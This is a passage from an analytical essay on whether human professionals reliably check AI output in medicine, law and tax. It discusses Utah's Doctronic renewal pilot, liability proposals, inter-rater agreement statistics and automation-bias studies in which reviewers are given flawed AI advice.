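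Courts have continued to punish lawyers who file AI-drafted work without checking it. In February 2026, a federal appeals court sanctioned a lawyer in *Fletcher v. Experian* who had used AI to draft much of a reply brief, had not verified it and then gave evasive answers when the judges asked for an explanation. The judges declined to adopt a special rule for AI because existing rules already require lawyers to check what they file. The tax practitioner Pramod Kumar Siva discusses the ruling in Bloomberg Government's *Don’t Trust AI, Always Verify. Tax Law Still Needs Humans* (2026).

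Siva argues that lawyers cannot delegate this duty, drawing on *United States v. Boyle*, a 1985 Supreme Court case. The court held that a taxpayer who files late cannot excuse himself by saying he left the filing to his lawyer. A taxpayer may rely on a lawyer's advice about what the law means, but he needs no legal training to see that a deadline has passed. In Siva's view, confirming that a cited case exists is a clerical task of the same kind, so a lawyer who leaves it to AI without checking the result fails to take ordinary care.

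This is a good argument about who should take the blame, but it doesn't settle who should do the checking. A paralegal with access to a legal database can confirm that a case exists, and so can a program that searches the database, probably with fewer mistakes than a tired partner. ChatGPT's assurance in *Mata* was worthless because ChatGPT had also invented the case. But deciding whether a real case supports the client's position takes legal judgement, so if a lawyer hands that decision to someone without such judgement, the case hasn't been properly verified.

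Under Circular 230, the US Treasury's rules for accountants, lawyers and others who represent taxpayers before the tax authority, practitioners may rely on another person's work if they took reasonable care in choosing, supervising and evaluating that person. Siva wants the Treasury to state that this defence does not cover generative AI. An accountant who cited a legal authority that the AI had invented would then be at fault even if she had been careful. Siva's reasons are that an AI system owes no loyalty, does not learn from correction as an employee does, and can repeat one error across thousands of tax returns.

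The proposal is less harsh than it sounds when the error is an invented authority, because a few minutes in a database will usually expose it. It would be much harsher if the Treasury extended it to subtle errors that even a careful expert might miss, such as applying a real rule to the wrong kind of trust. The concern about repetition is the strongest of the three, but it is also a reason to audit the software across many returns, which no single accountant can do.

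Reviewers also delegate to each other and to machines. The *National Law Review* article, which promotes this kind of workflow, recommends that firms mark AI drafts as approved by a named attorney and then reuse them with confidence. A lawyer who reuses such a draft would be trusting a colleague's approval, as the signing lawyer did in *Mata*, and the draft might not suit the new client's case. McClune cites a report by the news site 404 Media that several contractors lost their jobs grading OpenAI's answers for using AI to do the grading. Doctronic's plan includes a language model that reviews every patient conversation. Like a second doctor, this model helps only where its mistakes differ from those of the system it reviews.

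### Doctronic's doctors and the licensing board

None of these rules requires the reviewer to be independent of the seller, and neither does Utah's agreement with Doctronic.

| Rule | Licence | Competence in the case | Understanding of the system | Independence from the seller | Authority to say no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Not required | Required | Required | Not required | Required |
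| FDA condition for exempt software | Assumed | Assumed | Must be possible for each recommendation | Not required | Assumed |
| ABA Formal Opinion 512 | Assumed | Required | Required | Not required | Assumed |
| Utah's agreement with Doctronic | Required | Not specified | Required | Not required | Required |

In the Utah pilot, the company that sells the AI also supplies the doctors. The agreement refers to Doctronic's "in-house licensed physicians", and the state AI office confirms that each company employs the physician whose name goes on its renewals. Perrone reports that when the chatbot escalates a case, it transfers the patient to a doctor who works for Doctronic's telehealth service.

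The rate at which doctors agree with the software helps decide how soon the company can stop paying them to review every case. In Utah's newer pilots, which cover acne treatment and physical therapy, a company must reach at least 95 per cent agreement before review becomes lighter. Suppose the same threshold applied to 250 Doctronic renewals. If the reviewer rejected 20 of them, agreement would be 92 per cent and full review would continue. If she approved eight of those 20, agreement would be 95.2 per cent and the company could move to lighter review. She would need to be lenient in only about one case in 30, and she might not notice that she was.

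This incentive is not evidence that any Doctronic doctor has given way to it, and the company also has incentives to be cautious. It faces malpractice claims if its renewals cause harm. It also sells video visits with doctors, at $39 each when it applied to the state, so it might profit from sending more patients to them. Zach Boyd, who heads the AI office, told Perrone that the software had so far been too cautious, often passing uncontroversial decisions to doctors.

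The Utah Medical Board, which licenses the state's physicians, learned of the pilot only after it was live, although Doctronic had promised in its application to share results with the board. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members signed the letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. The board raised clinical objections, complained that nobody had consulted it, and warned against letting "AI or other financial motivations" override patient safety.

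The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the licensing division and the AI office made four main points:

1. A licensed physician was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot was already "operating safely at the standard of care".
2. Several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and the state had adopted many of the changes they suggested.
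3. The state had no financial interest in any company's success.
4. The board's role was advisory, and by writing the letter outside a public meeting its members had sidestepped the open-meetings law.

The first point was the most important, but it is weaker than it looks. Review by a licensed physician shows that someone with a licence saw each renewal, but she worked for a company with a stake in her agreeing. The state denied having any financial interest of its own, which does not address the company's interest. The board's letter had not mentioned who employed the reviewers either.

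The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, wrote in a June letter that agreement between the software and its physician reviewers does not by itself show that the software is safe. The college asked for independent, peer-reviewed evidence before any move to autonomous renewals.

The main parties each had some of the five qualifications. Doctronic's doctors had licences, training in the software and the formal power to refuse a renewal, but they were not independent of the seller. The board's clinicians had licences and medical experience and were independent of Doctronic, but they had no authority over the pilot. The board's chair, Alan Smith, summarised the message to Perrone as "No, you don't have a say in it". The state had the authority and was independent of the company, but the five members of the panel overseeing the pilot were AI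 specialists, and none was a doctor.

The board's independence has limits too. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute argues that opposition to medical AI comes mainly from health workers' economic fears, and doctors do stand to lose income if software takes over their routine work. But the board's two public members, who had not signed the original letter, were both present when the board ratified it unanimously in May, which is hard to explain by doctors' self-interest alone.

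The state has since moved somewhat closer to the critics' position. A working group from the board now meets the AI office regularly to discuss proposals. In October, Stevens (2026) reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the state was adding outside evaluators. In the first stage of the newer treatment pilots, two "independent" Utah-licensed physicians must approve each prescription, though "independent" could mean independent of each other or of the company.

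The state could deal with the remaining weakness quite cheaply. Doctronic's doctors could keep reviewing renewals, since they know the software well. Doctors with no tie to the company could judge a random sample of the same cases without seeing the first decision. If the outside doctors rejected noticeably more renewals, the state would have reason to distrust the agreement rate. The AI office already says it audits companies' key figures, so this would extend work it has promised to do.

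### Who pays when the reviewer misses an error

Software companies can reduce their legal risk by leaving final decisions to a human reviewer, whether or not the review reduces the risk to patients. In a wrongful-death case in Alabama involving a tool that screens for heart abnormalities, the courts did not hold the developer liable, because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes the case as background to a campaign by the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group.

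On 29 October 2026, the AMA published a framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, notes that the framework also criticizes indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, in which one party agrees to cover the other's legal losses. Utah protected itself this way by requiring Doctronic to cover any claims against the state that arise from the pilot.

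Two weeks later the AMA asked for federal and state laws to protect physicians when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended. AI companies would have to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. If a hospital, insurer or vendor required a doctor to use a particular product, that organisation would be responsible for harm caused by the product's errors.

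The proposal's effect depends on what "as intended" means. If the intended use includes checking the advice against the patient's record, a doctor who skips the check gets no protection, and the proposal is fairly modest. If it only means following the product's instructions, a doctor could approve advice without reading it and still be protected, and the patient would have to sue the software company instead.

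Under Utah's draft law on clinical AI, which also defines meaningful review, courts would presume that a clinician who acted on wrong AI advice met the standard of care if nothing the system showed her could reasonably have revealed the error. The patient's lawyer could overcome the presumption by proving that a reasonable provider would have caught the error. Nonalgorithmic explains that the presumption would not protect the hospital or the developer.

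Suppose a patient's bottle is labelled 5 mg and the software drafts a renewal for 10 mg. If the doctor's screen shows a photograph of the label, a jury could well find that the error was reasonably detectable. Suppose instead that another doctor stopped the drug last week and the software failed to retrieve the record. The reviewing doctor could not tell this from the screen, so the presumption would probably hold, and the patient would have to claim against the hospital or the developer.

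One drawback is that a doctor is safer from lawsuits when her screen shows less information. The FDA's condition has the opposite effect, because software that reveals the basis of its advice makes more errors detectable, and so makes the doctor answerable for more of them. Utah's drafters partly offset the drawback by leaving hospitals and developers open to lawsuits, so a hospital that buys software that shows little information may protect its doctors but increase its own risk.

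The draft is stricter about systems that act before any provider reviews the action. Anyone with the "authority or practical ability" to deploy, configure or disable the system could face a malpractice claim as if they were a health care provider, and the patient could recover the full amount from any one of them. This would certainly include the developer and might include a hospital that configures the system. No agreement with the state could waive malpractice liability.

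These proposals respond to the objection that reviewers take the blame for systems they cannot control. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the AMA's argument that nobody should expect physicians to protect patients from AI harm when so much of the technology's development and deployment is beyond their control. A doctor may receive a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results and have no way to see what is missing. She did not build the software and may not have chosen to use it, and the threat of a lawsuit cannot make her notice the missing results.

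But the doctor is often the last person who can prevent the harm, and some errors are obvious. If she answered for none of them, she would have less reason to check, and patients would lose the one responsible person whose name they know. Liability can be shared. The doctor can answer for errors she could have detected, the developer for defects in the software, and the hospital for giving her too little time to check. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that "different parties are responsible for different cases".

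This division of liability also explains why a stricter rule suits lawyers. A lawyer usually chooses whether to use AI, can look up any case it cites, and decides when the document is ready to file. It is fair to hold her fully responsible for an invented case, because she controlled everything needed to prevent it. A doctor working through a queue of renewals using software her employer bought has far less control.

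Another weakness of Utah's presumption affects the reviewer's authority to reject advice. The presumption protects a doctor who accepts wrong advice, but Nonalgorithmic describes no matching protection for a doctor who rejects advice that turns out to be right. The draft says that declining to use AI does not in itself breach the standard of care. However, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who disagree with AI are more likely to lose malpractice suits. A doctor unsure about a renewal would then have a legal reason to approve it. Legislators could correct the imbalance by giving the same presumption to a doctor who overrides the software and records a sound clinical reason at the time.

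## Professional judgement as ground truth

The third premise of the safeguard argument is that when a doctor and the software disagree, the doctor's judgement tends to be better. Protecting doctors who override the software makes most sense if this is true. Many studies of AI advice make the same assumption, taking a professional's answer as the ground truth and counting every departure from it as the AI's error. Such studies cannot find that the AI was right and the professional wrong, so testing the premise requires another way of deciding which answer is correct.

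### Four standards for a correct answer

An evaluator can score AI advice against one professional's opinion, a panel's consensus, an authoritative source or the later outcome. Any profession can ask for an opinion or convene a panel, but whether an authoritative source or a later outcome is available depends on the field.

| Standard | Medicine | Law | Accounting and tax | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
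| One professional's opinion | A doctor reads the scan | A lawyer reads the clause | An accountant reviews the tax treatment | Minutes to hours |
| A panel's consensus | Three radiologists settle on a reading | Several lawyers grade a memo | Analysts grade a disclosure, and senior specialists settle the splits | Days to weeks |
| An authoritative source | A guideline or drug label | A statute or reported case | The tax code or an accounting standard | Minutes, if the text settles the question |
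| The later outcome | A biopsy, or the patient's health years later | A court ruling | A tax audit | Days for a biopsy, often years for the rest |

Even a single opinion can take a long time. In *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI on real work tasks, experts in each occupation took more than an hour on average to compare pieces of work, and they agreed with each other 71 per cent of the time.

Checking an authoritative source is quick only when it directly contains the answer. A database can confirm that a court case exists, but not that page 322 of the judgment supports the lawyer's claim. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) took real citations, altered some to point to the wrong case or page, and asked three legal analysts which ones still supported the text. The analysts gave the expected answer 84 to 88 per cent of the time.

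Outcomes come late and cover few cases. The US tax authority generally has three years to assess more tax on a return, and it audits only a small fraction of returns. Most contracts never come before a judge. Doctors take biopsies from patients who already look suspicious, so a cancer that both the doctor and the AI missed may never enter the data. An outcome can also differ from what the AI was asked to judge. Renewing a patient's prescription may be sensible even if the patient has a stroke the following year.

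Researchers therefore often fall back on opinion, even where a better standard exists. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, examined 44 studies of AI that looks for inflammation around the roots of teeth. In 33 of them, the "correct" answer was a clinician's reading of the same image the AI had received. Five studies checked X-rays against a three-dimensional scan, and one checked them against tissue. Two used the results of treatment three and nine years later, which tests the AI's ability to predict recovery more than its ability to detect disease. Two combined a reading of the image with other information, and one did not make its standard clear.

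### How far experts agree

If two qualified people often give different answers to the same question, at least one of them is a poor standard for it. The simplest measure is the percentage of cases in which they agree, but people who give the same answer most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement, and p_e is the share that chance would produce, given how often each person gives each answer. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

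Suppose Dr Adams and Dr Brown each decide the same 100 renewals. Adams approves 80 and Brown approves 70. They both approve 60 and both refuse 10, so they agree in 70 per cent of cases. If their decisions were independent, both would approve in 0.8 × 0.7, or 56 per cent of cases, and both would refuse in 0.2 × 0.3, or 6 per cent, so they would agree in 62 per cent of cases by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or about 0.21, which is poor despite the 70 per cent agreement.

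Kappa can also mislead when one answer dominates, so readers need both kappa and the percentage agreement. If each doctor refuses only five of the 100 renewals, and never the same one, they agree in 90 per cent of cases. They would agree in 90.5 per cent by chance, so kappa is slightly negative. Similarly, Verma's analysts were unanimous about eight of the ten citations in one set, yet a version of kappa for three or more people came out at −0.07.

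The largest set of physicians' verdicts on AI answers comes from HealthBench, a test that OpenAI published in 2025. Physicians judged whether each answer met a stated criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements, made by 186 physicians, and found that physicians disagreed in 22.5 per cent of cases. Hardly any of the variation in verdicts came from some physicians being stricter than others. Physicians disagreed about as often on questions that medicine has not settled (13.4 per cent) as on straightforward ones (13.2 per cent). They disagreed far more often, in 28 per cent of cases, when the conversation left out relevant facts or used ambiguous wording. Missing facts and ambiguous wording account for only about 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement, and most of it remains unexplained.

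Physicians' verdicts differ, so neither an AI grader nor a doctor can match them very closely. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that an open-weight model, Gemma 4 31B, matched the HealthBench physicians' verdicts slightly better than the physicians matched one another, at 0.698 against 0.672 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This doesn't make the model a better judge of medicine, since it may only be more consistent.

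Agreement among professionals varies greatly with what they are asked to judge. In *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases*, five clinicians rated AI answers, and the reliability of a single rating was only 0.109 on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning*, two experts scored the final diagnoses that AI models gave for 30 written cases, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.931. Raters can also disagree seriously when overall reliability is fairly high. Six clinicians rated how chatbots handled suicide risk in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* and reached a reliability of 0.77. In the most common type of disagreement, 63 out of 229, one clinician chose "best practice" where another chose "high potential for harm".

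Agreement among lawyers also depends on the question they are asked. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) reports that graders agreed in 85.4 per cent of cases, with a kappa of 0.77, when they sorted the answers of legal research tools into correct, incomplete and invented. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), two lawyers working from a detailed list of the issues in each case agreed more closely, scoring 0.87 on a related measure.

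The accounting figure is much lower. Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *IFRS Compliance Verification*, asked three junior analysts whether passages from company accounts satisfied particular paragraphs of the international accounting standards. Pairs of analysts agreed 65.8 per cent of the time on average (kappa 0.39), although they all had the authoritative text in front of them. The researchers had deliberately chosen passages on which three AI models disagreed, so the figure describes hard cases rather than routine work, but hard cases are where a reviewer's judgement is supposed to be most useful.

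### When the AI is the more accurate of the two

Suppose a doctor and an AI system each answer yes or no to 1,000 renewals without seeing the other's answer. The AI is right 95 per cent of the time and the doctor 90 per cent. Their mistakes are independent, so the doctor is no more likely to err on the cases the AI gets wrong.

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 855 | 95 | 950 |
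| AI wrong | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The AI and the doctor agree in 860 of 1,000 cases, and both are right in 855 of them and wrong in five. In the other 140, the AI is right 95 times and the doctor 45 times. The AI is therefore 95 per cent accurate, but an evaluator who uses the doctor as ground truth would report 86 per cent. If the clinic always follows the doctor when they disagree, it fixes 45 of the AI's errors and introduces 95 new ones, so patients receive 100 wrong answers instead of the 50 they would receive from the AI alone.

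If the doctor is instead right 95 per cent of the time and the AI 90 per cent, they still agree in 86 per cent of cases. But the doctor is right in 95 of the 140 disagreements, and following her rather than the AI cuts the errors from 100 to 50. The agreement rate is the same in both situations, so the clinic can't use it to decide whom to follow.

Software can miss the 95 per cent agreement threshold in Utah's newer pilots because it is more accurate than the doctor it is compared with. If a doctor is right 90 per cent of the time, flawless software would agree with her only 90 per cent of the time and fail, while software that copied all her mistakes would pass.

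Real errors are rarely independent. Suppose the AI and the doctor are as accurate as in the table, but the doctor is also wrong in 40 of the 50 cases the AI gets wrong, perhaps because both read the same incomplete record. They now agree in 930 cases, and the AI's apparent accuracy rises from 86 to 93 per cent, although neither has improved. The agreed cases now include 40 wrong answers, up from five, and nobody will look for them there. The AI is right in 60 of the 70 disagreements. Always following the doctor still leaves 100 errors, however the mistakes overlap, because the final answers are all hers.

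Dental X-rays show how large the effect of shared errors could be. In a study of jaws from human cadavers, people reading a single digital X-ray found only 27 per cent of the inflamed roots that tissue samples confirmed. Alkhattab and Bokhary apply this figure to an AI that reproduces such readings. Of 100 diseased teeth, the human reader would find 27. An AI that agreed with 90 per cent of the reader's positive findings would flag about 24 of these, and might flag one or two of the other diseased teeth by accident. Its published sensitivity, the share of diseased cases it finds, would be 90 per cent when measured against the reader's findings, but it would find only about 26 per cent of the diseased teeth. They present this as a scenario, not an estimate for any product, since a real system might see things the reader missed.

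One family of commercial dental software has been tested against both human judgement and three-dimensional scans. It found 92.3 per cent of the lesions that two people had seen on the same X-rays. In a different study, with scans as the standard, it found 47.9 per cent of affected teeth, while clinicians found 65.3 per cent. The studies differed in size and in patients, so the choice of standard may not explain the whole gap. Still, clinicians found more disease than the software when measured against the scans, the better standard, which is consistent with the third premise. In Google's study of guardrailed AMIE, by contrast, doctors' edits worsened more of the AI's diagnoses than they improved. Whether the professional or the AI is the better guide therefore has to be determined for each task.

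### Panels and models of reliability

A panel can turn mediocre individual judgements into a good standard. If three doctors are each right 90 per cent of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right 97.2 per cent of the time. Scored against this majority, the AI that is 95 per cent accurate would appear to be about 92.5 per cent accurate. It would lose 2.5 percentage points instead of the nine it loses against a single doctor, but the scoring would take three times the labour.

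Panels also need a way to settle disagreements, a process evaluators call adjudication. In Akasukpe and colleagues' study, all three analysts assessed 161 of the passages without seeing the AI models' answers or each other's. They were unanimous on 81, split two to one on 75 and gave three different answers on five. Two senior specialists then reviewed every split, along with 21 passages that analysts had flagged as difficult. The specialists could not agree on two of the five three-way splits, so the researchers dropped those two passages from the data.

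An adjudicator's label is final, but it may still be wrong. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* that evaluators should treat the adjudicator's answer as one more expert's opinion, since a different adjudicator might have chosen differently. Their evidence comes from chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled. Three other radiologists matched the majority about 95 per cent of the time when the five were nearly unanimous, but only 63 per cent when the five had split three to two, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

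On such contested images, a weak system can look as good as a specialist. Elangovan and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, which newer models have since replaced, on spotting tubes, pacemakers and other devices. On a 100-point scale that penalises missed findings and false alarms, both models scored more than 22 points below the human readers where the five radiologists agreed, but slightly above them where the five were split. Averaging the results for all the images would hide this weakness, so Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting clear and contested cases separately.

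A simple majority gives a careless reviewer the same vote as a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each reviewer's error rates without knowing the true answers. The method works in rounds:

1. Take the majority answer in each case as a provisional truth.
2. Estimate from this how often each reviewer errs on each kind of case.
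3. Recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to the reviewers who seem reliable.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

For example, suppose two doctors who are each right 70 per cent of the time want to renew a prescription, one who is right 95 per cent of the time wants to refuse, and the two options were equally likely to be correct beforehand. Each vote for renewal multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.7/0.3, so the two together multiply them by about 5.4. The vote for refusal divides the odds by 0.95/0.05, or 19. The resulting odds of renewal being correct are 0.29 to 1, so the more accurate doctor's judgement outweighs the other two, and refusal has about a 78 per cent probability of being correct.

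The method needs several reviewers on the same cases. In HealthBench, 94 per cent of cases had exactly two, so a disagreement was usually a tie. The method also assumes that, for a given true answer, reviewers make mistakes independently. If the two less reliable doctors learned the same outdated rule from the same teacher, the method counts one opinion twice. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that methods with this assumption can choose the wrong label when reviewers share errors, even if every reviewer's error rate is estimated correctly.

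Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much the errors of nine AI models overlapped when they judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. A panel of k members has roughly k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes, where φ is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.391, the nine models had the equivalent of 2.18 independent votes. The panel's majority was right 72 per cent of the time, hardly better than its best member, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94 per cent. Dawid and Skene's method and other weighting schemes closed at most 11 per cent of such gaps. Human professionals' errors may overlap less than those of AI models, but an organisation that uses one AI model to check another should expect far less than two independent opinions.

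More approvals of the same answer may add very little. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, show mathematically that if reviewers share a persistent bias, a system that treats their approvals as independent can become almost certain of a wrong label. Under some conditions, asking someone to produce a new answer can reveal information that another approval would not. For a doubtful prescription renewal, a pharmacist who works from the dispensing history is probably more useful than a third doctor who reads the same summary as the first two.

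### Labels from reviewers who saw the AI's answer

The doctor in the 1,000-case example answered without seeing the AI's advice. In ordinary review she sees it, and her decision often becomes the label later used to score the AI. If automation bias leads her to accept advice she would otherwise have rejected, the AI's own advice has influenced that label.

Suppose she adopts the AI's answer in two of every five disagreements, whether or not it is right. The 140 disagreements fall to 84, and the AI's apparent accuracy rises from 86 to 91.6 per cent. Seeing the advice also improves her own answers, from 900 right to 920, because the AI was right in most of the cases where she changed her mind. But she now flags only 27 of the AI's 50 errors, compared with 45 when she worked alone. If she always adopted the AI's answer, the AI would appear perfect. Utah's agreement rates could be inflated in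 the same way, because the doctors who approve renewals see the software's proposal.

Experienced specialists miss faults in AI answers when they have nothing to compare them with. In *Human and AI collaboration failures and model performance gaps in cardiac surgery* (2026), senior surgeons rated five models' answers to 15 difficult cases. They could then change their ratings after seeing reference answers from another panel of surgeons. They changed 7.57 per cent of all ratings from favourable to unfavourable and 2.59 per cent the other way. Some of these changes may reflect deference to the panel, but the imbalance suggests that the first ratings were too generous.

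AI output can also become the standard directly. In *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases*, three physicians rated GPT-4's answers the most accurate, and the researchers then used those answers as the reference for grading other models automatically. They excluded GPT-4 from that comparison, but a model could still lose marks for correcting one of GPT-4's mistakes.

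An AI can also learn the errors in its training labels, and those errors then count as correct if the test uses labels from the same source. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) had 51 secondary-school students look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without an AI trained on a public collection's labels. When the answers were scored against labels from that collection, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4 per cent without the AI to 65.3 per cent with it. Three radiology readers, one fully qualified and two in training, then graded the images without seeing those labels or the AI's answers. On the 27 images they considered clear, the students' accuracy measured against the readers' grades rose only from 78.4 to 80.8 per cent, a difference that could have been due to chance. These grades were an imperfect standard too, because the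 readers called the other 23 images indeterminate and agreed little on the full grading scale before discussing the images (kappa 0.181).

The usual remedy is to have reviewers write down an answer before they see the AI's. This keeps the AI's output from influencing the label, but Alkhattab and Bokhary point out that it doesn't help when a lesion isn't visible on the X-ray. Correcting that error takes information the AI did not have, such as a scan, a tissue sample or a conversation with the patient.

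### What the professional knows and the software doesn't

The best defence of professional judgement is that professionals may know relevant facts the AI wasn't given, which holds even if the AI is the better diagnostician. A doctor may have known the patient for years. She knows which tests the local hospital can do this week and what the patient is willing to put up with, and she may have heard something that isn't in the record. An accountant may know that a client is about to sell the business. Studies that give the AI and the professional the same written case remove these advantages.

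Local knowledge is the easiest of these to test on paper, and professionals did worse than AI models in one such test. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, clinicians in Kenya and five AI models answered cases written in Kenya. Both groups did almost perfectly on relevance to the local context. Clinicians had an 11 per cent chance of a high rating for leaving out nothing critical, while every model had a chance above 90 per cent. The clinicians may have known more than they wrote down, and written cases already contain the local facts that somebody thought important.

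Physicians did much better on real queries about medicines. Three evaluators in *Human vs. artificial intelligence* preferred the physicians' answers to ChatGPT's in 97 to 100 per cent of 70 comparisons. They agreed much less about why, with one finding factual errors in 32.9 per cent of the chatbot's answers and another in 55.7 per cent. Their shared preference is decent evidence that the physicians' answers were better, but any one evaluator's list of errors would have been an unreliable ground truth.

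Advice that depends on a person's values needs a different standard, which is that person's own preferences. An 85-year-old may prefer a higher risk of stroke to the dizziness his tablets cause, and neither a biopsy nor a panel of experts can show that he is wrong. A client may want to settle a lawsuit she would probably win. On such questions, a professional's judgement has more authority than the software's only if she has asked what the person wants and does not substitute her own preference.

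Professionals have the strongest case for overriding an AI system that diagnoses better than they do when they know a fact it lacks. Suppose a man tells a clinic's AI system that he has had a dry cough for a month. On the facts the system receives, it is right in 95 per cent of such cases and his doctor in 90 per cent. It suggests the after-effects of a virus and advises him to wait. His doctor knows from a call with the hospital that he recently started ramipril, a blood-pressure drug that often causes a dry cough. The drug isn't in his record yet, and he forgot to mention it. She rejects the advice and changes the drug.

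She is right to do so, but her advantage comes from the phone call, not from her skill at diagnosis. If a receptionist had taken the call and added "ramipril" to the record, the system might have reached the same answer.

The size of this advantage depends on how often such facts are missing. Suppose a crucial fact is missing in 40 of 1,000 cases, and the system gets all 40 wrong. It is right in 95 per cent of the other 960, or 912 cases. The doctor knows all the facts and is right in 90 per cent of all 1,000, or 900 cases. If the clinic follows her only when she can name a fact the system lacked, it gets 912 + 36, or 948 cases right. If it adds the missing fact and runs the system again, and the system is then as accurate as usual, it gets 950 right. Both policies get more cases right than always following the doctor or always following the system. Both also require the doctor to see what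 information the system used, so that she can tell what was missing.

A critic could object that experienced doctors often notice that a patient looks ill before they can say why, and that a rule requiring a stated fact would discard that knowledge. The objection is reasonable, and a clinic can test it by following up the patients whose doctors overrode the AI without giving a reason. If most of those patients needed the change, the doctors' unexplained judgement should prevail. A doctor's seniority is not a reason to assume this before someone has checked.

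## How often professionals catch AI errors

The fourth premise of the safeguard argument is that reviewers detect errors in practice. A doctor may know that a patient has just started ramipril, but this helps the patient only if the doctor notices that the software's advice doesn't fit. Researchers have tested this premise mainly by giving doctors advice that the researchers knew was wrong and counting how often the doctors followed it.

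A reviewer can fall short of appropriate reliance by accepting wrong advice, which researchers call misuse of automation, or by rejecting correct advice, which they call disuse. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), disuse often results from false alarms. Misuse includes errors of commission, such as renewing a prescription at double the dose because the software proposed it, and errors of omission, such as overlooking a drug interaction because the software didn't flag it.

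A good experiment measures both how often reviewers accept wrong AI advice and how often they reject correct advice, since a reviewer could avoid the first error entirely by rejecting everything, or the second by accepting everything. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved decisions, while wrong advice made them less accurate than decisions made without AI.

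### Planted errors

In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi's team at Lahore University of Management Sciences ran the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ordinary medical references and recommendations from GPT-4o, a model OpenAI has since superseded. Half of the physicians were offered the model's unaltered recommendations. The other half were offered recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases.

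Three physicians, who did not know which participants had received which advice, scored each answer's list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each diagnosis, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9 per cent with sound advice and 73.3 per cent with flawed advice, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The participating physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases with sound advice and 76.1 per cent with flawed advice. Using the AI was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 per cent of each group used it.

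These averages understate the harm from the errors, because the group given flawed advice still received good advice on three cases. If that group did as well on those three as the other group did, it got about 62 per cent of the cases with planted errors right, which suggests that physicians caught around 60 per cent of the errors. The rate was probably lower among those who read the wrong advice, since some physicians never consulted it.

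The trial had no group working without AI, so it compares bad advice with good advice and can't show whether the physicians would have done better alone. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected in a reply that bad information from a human colleague has the same effect. They may well be right, but the trial can't settle this because no physician received the same errors from a person. Their objection weakens the case against AI more than it strengthens the case for review. If doctors tend to pass on the mistakes of any adviser they trust, their approval is limited evidence that advice from either a person or an AI was sound.

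The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists did worse. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated only 20 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with about 80 per cent when it was right. With wrong suggestions, moderately experienced readers rated 25 per cent correctly and very experienced readers 46 per cent. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group missed more than half of the errors. The suggestions did not come from a real AI, and a product that was wrong 30 per cent of the time would probably not stay in use.

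### An AI that stops working

Software can also work well for months and then fail, perhaps because of a technical fault or a change in the patient population. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) simulated such a failure with 48 participants in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They call all the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students.

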